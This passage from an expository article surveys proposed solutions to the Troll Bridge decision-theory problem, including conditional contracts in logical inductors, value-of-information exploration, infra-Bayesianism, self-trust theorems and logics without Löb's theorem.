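Demski found no way for the logical traders to profit without refunds, but hasn't proved that none exists. A reader suggests that the logical traders would win if the market kept the price of the untaken action constant. Eisenstat once defended the physical traders' beliefs on other grounds, arguing that an agent might suspect that the predictor fills the box only when the agent takes one box as an experiment. No experiment could refute this suspicion. Demski replies that a learning rule shouldn't favour the physical traders just because such a suspicion is possible, since an agent ought to be able to solve the five-and-ten problem by trying both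 bills.

### Conditional contracts

Refundable bets let an agent learn from experience, but the ordinary kind fails in the bridge problem. In a standard market, a trader bets on "a safe crossing, given crossing" by combining a bet on "the agent crosses and gets 10" with a bet on "the agent stays", which returns the stake if it does. Once PA proves that crossing ends in an explosion, "the agent crosses and gets 10" is refuted and its share is worth nothing. The conditional price of a safe crossing then drops to zero, even if no bridge has ever exploded.

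Demski therefore proposes a conditional contract whose two parts traders can't separate. It pays out according to what happens if the agent crosses and is refunded if the agent stays. A proof alone doesn't settle the contract. A trader who finds the Löbian proof and buys contracts on an explosion gets the stake back if the agent stays, loses it if the agent crosses safely, and makes money only if the bridge explodes, so the price can keep reflecting what happens when the agent crosses. Demski admits that this "sounds like a huge hack".

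The proposal also departs from the standard ratio formula for conditional probability, because the price of a conditional contract could violate the formula even when the condition has a positive probability. Some philosophers already reject the formula as a definition because they want to allow conditions with probability zero, but they still accept it whenever the probability is positive.

An agent that uses these contracts would probably still need a chicken rule, because contracts on an action it never takes are always refunded, so it learns nothing from them. Adding the rule doesn't automatically revive the Löbian proof. If the agent crosses, either the rule made it cross or the contract prices favoured crossing, and those prices are a good reason to cross.

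The capped market in *Passing Troll Bridge* also weakens a proof's effect on the agent's choice, but it does so by making all prices respond slowly to proofs. Conditional contracts protect only the prices the agent uses to choose, so its ordinary beliefs can respect logic fully.

### A troll that checks the counterfactuals

A critic in the comments under *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that the problem will simply move. Suppose the agent gets its counterfactuals from some system T instead of PA. The original troll is then harmless, because a contradiction in T doesn't make PA inconsistent. But a new troll could blow up the bridge if the agent crosses and T is inconsistent. The old proof then works inside T:

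1. Suppose T proves that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if T also proves that crossing yields something better.
3. So T is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.
4. If T proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, T proves it, and the agent stays.

The argument requires T to resemble PA in several ways, and Demski answers that T should be too weak for the argument to work. Subjective counterfactuals obey very few rules and can violate logic, so step 4 need not hold. The critic finds this unsatisfying, because someone who imagines crossing should be able to draw conclusions from that. And if we knew which feature of PA to leave out of T, we could use a logic without that feature for everything and wouldn't need a separate system for counterfactuals.

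Demski accepts part of the criticism. A learner that starts with no logic could come to trust a PA-like system and become vulnerable again. Conditional contracts don't rule this out, since an unfortunate distribution of money among the traders could have the same effect. The proposal makes it permissible for a rational agent to cross, but doesn't show that refusing to cross is irrational.

The critic also argues that a good learner should learn to make good inferences, so it should end up refusing to cross if nobody can identify a bad inference in the Löbian argument. Demski identifies one in the step from "B and A are not both true" to "A would be false if B were true", which treats a material implication as a counterfactual.

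A reader of *Troll Bridge* proposes a variant in which the troll punishes agents whose counterfactuals don't match reality. If PA has proved that crossing yields −10 and the agent crosses while expecting 10, its expectation seems plainly wrong. Demski objects that the expectation conflicts with a proof, not with anything that has happened. An agent that has safely crossed many such bridges has good evidence for expecting 10. The reader treats the proof as reality, which assumes that counterfactuals must follow provable implications. Demski thinks any solution has to give up that assumption.

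### What nobody has built yet

Demski hasn't constructed a theory that meets these requirements. One route needs axioms strong enough for the logical traders to win in Newcomb's problem but weak enough for the agent to cross the bridge. The other needs a working market in conditional contracts. Demski recalls that someone may once have designed something similar for logical inductors, but Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat couldn't quickly reconstruct it. It probably responded to proofs in the unwanted way.

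Either route would also need a proof that the agent learns what its actions do. Such a proof would have to assume that the agent gets informative feedback and that no action it might try is catastrophic. For the permissive theory, the proof would probably also have to exclude problems like Newcomb's, where the agent seems unable to learn.

The post originally described the problem of counterfactuals as "mostly settled", but Demski later wished for a more modest phrase because the mathematics still had to be done. Readers have since asked whether anyone has attempted it, and nobody in the discussion has answered. One reader reports a theory under which the agent crosses the bridge and its counterfactuals agree with its conditional expectations, but has not fully formalised it. The theory has no account of learning, and whether the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem depends on how the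 problem is written down.

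## What would let an agent weigh such a risk by its probability and size?

An agent that treated the troll as an ordinary hazard would cross whenever the chance of an explosion was below 10 / (10 + h), where h is the harm. It could do this only if supposing "I cross" did not raise that chance to one. The failures of earlier proposals suggest five requirements for such an agent. These are not a published standard, although Demski argues for several of them.

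1. Every action open to the agent has a defined value.
2. A proof that begins by supposing an action does not, by itself, fix the value of that action.
3. The agent's doubt about its own soundness enters the calculation as a probability multiplied by a harm.
4. When the agent takes an action, the result matches its estimate.
5. The agent experiments when the information is worth the risk, and no rule forces it to.

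An agent that compares actions needs a value for each of them. Demski and Garrabrant point out that conditioning on an action of probability zero gives 0/0, and that the troll punishes agents that use either of the usual fixes, the chicken rule and random exploration. The agent therefore needs another way to assign a value to such an action.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* sets a strict standard, under which an agent fully solves the problem only if it crosses the bridge while still giving probability one to whatever it has proved. Such an agent believes the material implication "if I cross, the bridge blows up", so that belief cannot by itself determine the value of crossing. The agent still can't ignore proofs, because in Newcomb's problem it needs what it can prove about the closed box. A proof may inform its estimate, as an expert's warning would, and experience may outweigh it.

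Weighing self-doubt is also compatible with the troll's rule. In the version in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses without believing that crossing has positive expected value. An agent that sees a one-in-a-million chance of a fault and weighs it against a modest harm has a good reason to cross. The same agent should stay if the harm is a billion. An agent that ignored its self-doubt would wrongly cross in the second case too.

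Demski wants counterfactuals to be "empirically grounded", meaning that whenever the agent takes the action, it should see what it predicted. Without this requirement, an agent free to discount proofs could believe anything, including that a bridge is safe when it collapses every day.

### Experiments that are worth their cost

Suppose an agent has ten possible actions, one of which is to press a button that destroys the world. It explores at random on 1% of days, choosing evenly among the ten, so each day it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of pressing the button. The chance that it has pressed the button passes one half in under two years and reaches 97% in ten.

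Exploring less and less often doesn't solve this. If the agent never stops making random experiments, and each one has the same chance of pressing the button, it will eventually press the button with probability one. If the rate of experimentation falls so fast that the agent stops experimenting, it may stop before it has learned what it needed to know.

The alternative is to experiment for the value of information, meaning what the agent expects to gain from the better choices that a result would allow. Suppose the bridge is either always safe or always explodes, a single crossing reveals which, and the agent will have N chances to cross. Let q be the probability it gives to the bad case. If the first crossing succeeds, the agent can cross every time and collect 10N. If it fails, the agent loses h once and stays from then on. Trying the bridge is worthwhile when

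q < 10N / (10N + h)

For N = 1 this is the ordinary threshold. If the harm is a million, a single crossing is worth the risk only if q is below about 1 in 100,000, but with a thousand crossings to come, the agent should accept a risk of almost 1%. Pressing the button has no comparable advantage, because the harm is enormous and the information can't improve later choices if the world ends.

However, an agent that experiments only when it sees a reason to can stay stuck in a false belief, like the agent that never departs from its routine. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such beliefs exist for any deterministic routine in any deterministic environment.

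At the bridge, the Löbian proof also sets q to one, so the experiment has no value. Voluntary exploration therefore solves the button problem but not the troll problem, unless something else stops the proof from setting q to one.

Thompson sampling, which acts on a randomly chosen hypothesis, can correct such false beliefs, but its randomness can also leave the agent unable to affect the world. Meulemans and colleagues note that such an agent still meets the usual long-run standard of optimality, because every policy is optimal once its actions make no difference. They regard safe exploration that can also overcome false beliefs as an open problem.

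Several frameworks meet some of the five requirements. Demski has commented on how one of them, infra-Bayesianism, relates to Troll Bridge. Nobody appears to have published an assessment of how the others handle Troll Bridge, so what follows about their behaviour there is inferred from their definitions.

### Judging advice by its results

Oesterheld and colleagues' theory of bounded inductive rationality doesn't need a value for every action, because it defines a reward only for the option the agent actually takes. They motivate this with a choice between a sure payment of 1/2 and an option that pays 1 if the agent's program takes the sure payment, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options and always took the better one would contradict itself. If it took the sure payment, the other option would be worth 1, and if it took the other option, that option would be worth 0,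 which is less than the sure payment.

Their agent learns to take the sure payment by running an auction in each round among hypotheses that each recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays the amount it promised and receives the resulting reward. A hypothesis that promises too much loses money, and it can't later bid more than it has left. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so that none is shut out forever, but the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero. The procedure needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it evaluates.

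Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option reliably gives a reward of at least a certain amount, and the agent can efficiently identify that option and the amount, then the agent's long-run average reward is at least that high. The same holds for an option's average reward when the agent cannot predict the rewards any better than by that average.

This is enough to weigh a recurring danger. Suppose the harm is 990 and the bridge collapses unpredictably on 1 crossing in 200. The theory requires rewards between 0 and 1, so let a safe crossing be worth 1, staying 0.99, and a collapse 0. Crossing averages 0.995, and the agent has to cross almost every day to match that. If the bridge collapses on 1 crossing in 50, crossing averages 0.98, which is less than staying, so the agent has to stay almost every day.

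The troll's threat isn't a recurring danger, because PA is either consistent or not, and this never changes. The agent learns to cross the original troll's bridge by crossing and surviving. It never multiplies the probability of a fault by the harm. Its guarantees also concern long-run averages, which no finite number of explosions can change.

The theory handles the button badly. Suppose a hypothesis recommends pressing it and promises the maximum reward every day. The agent may keep rejecting this hypothesis only if it keeps testing it, which requires pressing the button. However, the theory covers only agents that seek the highest reward in the current round and disregard the effects on later rounds.

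### Universes in which the agent crosses

Meulemans and colleagues keep expected utility and give every action a value. Their agent considers many possible "universes", each of which generates both what the agent observes and what it does. To evaluate an action, the agent conditions on taking it, which gives more weight to universes in which it was likely to take that action. It then averages the rewards across universes using these weights.

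To avoid dividing by zero, the agent must give positive probability to every possible history and every next action, a condition called a "grain of uncertainty". Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet it. If the true universe, with the agent in it, is among those considered, the agent's predictions provably converge to the truth. This result covers the events the agent actually experiences, including its own choices, but it doesn't guarantee correct estimates for actions the agent never takes.

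The agent updates on actions and observations, and nothing in its definition makes it adopt every theorem of PA. So the Löbian proof need not determine its estimate. Suppose it considers these three universes at the bridge, with weights chosen for illustration:

| Universe | Weight | Chance that the agent crosses | Result of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound logic, and the agent stays | nearly 1 | 0 | none |
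| Faulty logic | 1 in a trillion | 1 | explosion |
| Sound logic, but the agent moves at random | 1 in a million | 1/2 | safe |

Almost all the crossings in this table are harmless slips, so the probability of an explosion given that the agent crosses is about two in a million. The agent's choice again depends on the size of the harm, h. It crosses if h is 10, because crossing is then worth nearly 10, but stays if h is a billion, because crossing is then worth about −1,990.

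The agent still uses the wrong probability, though. It thinks the chance of a fault is one in a trillion, but it evaluates crossing as if the chance were about two million times greater. The figure depends on how often the agent expects to slip, which has no bearing on whether the bridge is safe.

A universe in which everything is random would give a worse answer. If explosions and safe crossings are equally likely in that universe, and it accounts for nearly all the crossings the agent can imagine, crossing is worth about 0 when h is 10, whatever the troll is like. If the troll punished slips as well as faults, the agent would again be nearly certain of an explosion.

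Meulemans and colleagues consider it an advantage that their agent needs no logical counterfactuals. The agent acts as if its choice decided which universe it lives in. This helps in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, where cooperating selects a universe in which the copy cooperates too. But Demski objects to this same reasoning at the bridge, because crossing seems to select a universe in which logic is broken.

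### Doubt without a number

Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism, argues that an agent must be uncertain about its own future behaviour in a way that cannot be expressed as a single probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is roughly a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility across the set.

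In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, Kosoy introduces Newcomb's problem through a predictor called Omega, which can simulate the person choosing. An infra-Bayesian agent can handle the problem by leaving Omega's prediction open and imagining an infinite reward, nicknamed "Nirvana", whenever its action contradicts the prediction. Such cases never occur, and the agent ignores them because it looks only at the worst case. The worst remaining result is $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one.

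Kosoy says this method breaks down if the agent has a single probability distribution over its own behaviour, because most of the policies it might consider would then lead to Nirvana. The agent's counterfactuals are meaningful only if it leaves open what it will do.

Demski doubts that Troll Bridge translates into the infra-Bayesian setting. The Löbian argument needs an agent that respects logic, and infra-Bayesian agents don't do so by definition. The troll could punish some feature of how the agent learns, as it could with an ordinary reinforcement learner, but the result might be too unlike the original problem to be interesting.

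Demski doesn't count this as a defect, and finds it plausible that infra-Bayesian agents would handle the bridge by eventually discarding the hypotheses that fail there. But such a success might explain little. A very capable learner probably does some logical reasoning internally, even if its learning algorithm isn't defined in terms of logic, and we would still want to know how that reasoning deals with the troll. Kosoy has suggested studying the problem in an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, without predicting the outcome.

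Such an agent's choice also depends on which distributions its hypothesis contains. If they include every probability of a fault from zero to one, an explosion is certain in the worst case. The agent then values crossing at −h and refuses to cross however small the harm h is, just as if it had found the Löbian proof. If they include only probabilities up to some limit q, crossing is worth 10(1 − q) − hq. With a limit of one in a million, the agent crosses if the harm is a million but refuses if it is a billion.

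An infra-Bayesian agent can weigh the risk if it assumes nothing about how it will behave but limits how much it doubts its own soundness. An agent that respected logic would find it harder to separate these two uncertainties, because PA proves that the agent crosses if and only if there is a fault.

Kosoy says the absence of traps, meaning mistakes that the agent can never recover from, is roughly sufficient for learning. The destroy-the-world button is a trap, so this condition excludes it by assumption. The general conditions for learning were still an open question when Kosoy and Demski discussed them.

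### Agents that trust their own decisions

Another test of a decision procedure is whether an agent using it would want to replace it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies this for updateless agents that maximise expected utility. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. One version chooses a whole policy covering every situation, and another chooses its response to each situation separately.

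They prove that the version that chooses a complete policy never strictly prefers to rewrite itself if the world is fair. Formally, a world is fair if any two policies that lead to the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility, whether or not they involve self-modification. The idea is that in a fair world, an agent doesn't do worse because of the details of how it thinks, any more than because it's written in C++ instead of Python.

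The bridge can satisfy the formal condition, which is narrower than the idea behind it. The idea itself seems to rule out the troll, since the troll cares about the agent's reasons. Suppose the logic-respecting agent from the probabilistic version of the problem has a third action, which is to rewrite itself as the one-line program "return cross". The troll is still the original one, which blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent, and the chicken rule now covers the new action too.

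The Löbian proof then works for rewriting as it did for crossing. If PA proved that rewriting led to an explosion, the agent would rewrite itself only because of the chicken rule, which applies only if PA is inconsistent.

The agent expects a utility of −h whether it crosses as it is or rewrites itself into a program that crosses. Both options lead to the same behaviour, so fairness requires them to have the same expected utility. The agent therefore has no incentive to rewrite itself, even though the rewritten program would cross safely, which shows that an agent can trust its own decision procedure completely and still be wrong about the bridge.

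Demski and colleagues also prove a theorem for agents that choose each response separately. The theorem has several extra assumptions. One is that the agent is certain its actions follow from its decision rule, even if it doesn't know what they will be. Such an agent gives no probability to a fault making it act, which is the risk the agent at the bridge needs to weigh. Another assumption is that the agent knows how good its future choice will be before it knows what it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the quality of your next chess move in advance, and call it a weakness of the proof.

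Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, which was encouraging. But this doesn't help in the Troll Bridge problem, where the agent gives probability one to whatever Peano arithmetic proves.

### Logics without Löb's theorem

One could also try to keep Löb's theorem from applying to the agent. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, notes that the theorem applies to an agent's beliefs, and not just to proofs in PA, if the agent can consider self-referential sentences, believes everything its logic proves, draws the consequences of its beliefs, and believes that it has the beliefs it has. Most standard logics of knowledge and belief include or imply this last condition, called positive introspection.

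Ahrenbach replaces positive introspection with the weaker condition that an agent believes something only if, for all it believes, it might know it. The agent can then hold a belief without being sure that it amounts to knowledge. This allows self-doubt and blocks the usual derivation of Löb's theorem. But the logics contain no probabilities, actions or utilities, so they don't yet describe an agent that can make decisions. Ahrenbach leaves their behaviour in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma to later research.

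Even with a decision rule added, these logics of belief might not help at the bridge. Changing the logic that describes an agent's beliefs does not change the rules that provability in PA obeys. If the agent accepts PA's theorems and uses them to value its actions, it can still find the Löbian proof. To block the argument, the agent would have to stop deriving the value of an action from PA, and it could do that without changing its logic of belief.

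The logics also have a difficulty with self-reference. They include the principles that whatever an agent knows is true and that it knows everything the logic proves. Let N be the sentence "the agent does not know N".

1. If the agent knew N, then N would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know N.
2. That is what N states, so the logic has proved N.
3. The agent knows everything the logic proves, so it knows N. This contradicts step 1.

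This is a form of the paradox of the knower, and it doesn't use positive introspection. The logics are consistent as long as they can't express N, but Ahrenbach argues that a logic for humanlike agents has to allow such sentences. Dropping positive introspection may therefore protect the agent's beliefs but not its knowledge.

### Stopping before the proof

The commenter under *Troll Bridge* who suggested that the agent stop thinking, or erase the proof from its beliefs, would have the agent use EDT for both decisions. Every so often, the agent considers "stop thinking about this" as an action and evaluates it like any other. It might also reason in an order that lets it recognize a dangerous line of thought before reaching the damaging conclusion. If it recognizes the danger too late, it restores its earlier beliefs, marks the path to the proof as forbidden, and explores a different one.

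The agent then needs a rule for when to roll back. If it rolled back after every discovery that lowered its expected utility, it would ignore all bad news. The commenter would have the agent use EDT to choose a rule, and expects the agent to reject this one because agents that delude themselves get poor results. A rule that applied only to Troll Bridge proofs should do better.

The commenter adds that such an agent might never face a valid proof of this kind. If it crossed, it might have done so because it had avoided a line of thought. It considers such avoidance sensible, so crossing would no longer imply a fault.

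Demski asks what reasoning tells the agent to stop. If it is the Troll Bridge proof, the agent has already found it by the time it stops. Rolling back has a similar problem. An agent restored to exactly its earlier state would think the same thoughts again, so something about it must differ. It may then notice that it is avoiding a certain path and work out why. To prevent this, the decision to roll back must depend only on what the agent knew before it found the proof, which amounts to deciding in advance to stop.

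Limiting how long the agent can think doesn't solve the problem either, because Löb's theorem also holds for proofs of limited length. Earlier versions of that result assumed that a logical system can confirm a proof with a second proof whose length is at most proportional to the first's. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that the result still holds if the second proof's length is at most polynomial in the first's, and proves this bound instead of assuming it. The agent therefore can't rely on slow proof-checking to keep it from finding the Löbian proof.

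More broadly, Demski objects that the proposal assumes a solution to another hard problem, which is how to use a piece of reasoning only when it helps. Demski and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a bet on a coin that may be biased. You first watch some practice tosses, which give you some evidence about the bias. Omega then tosses the coin once. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it pays you $100 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads.

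Whether you should use the evidence from the practice tosses depends on how Omega uses it. If Omega predicts what you would do after the tosses you actually saw, you should use them and be willing to pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over every series of tosses you might have seen, with all biases equally likely beforehand, you should ignore what you saw and pay, as you would for a fair coin.

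An agent that could treat its own thoughts in this way might know when to disregard a proof. But it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking, and nobody has yet found conditions that make a logical inductor reason like this.

Demski's approach, like stopping and rolling back, tries to give the agent an expectation about crossing that doesn't depend on what it can prove. The commenter accepts the proof as evidence of what would happen on the bridge, and so has to find a way for the agent to ignore good evidence. Because Demski denies that the proof is evidence of this, the agent can cross while still believing it.
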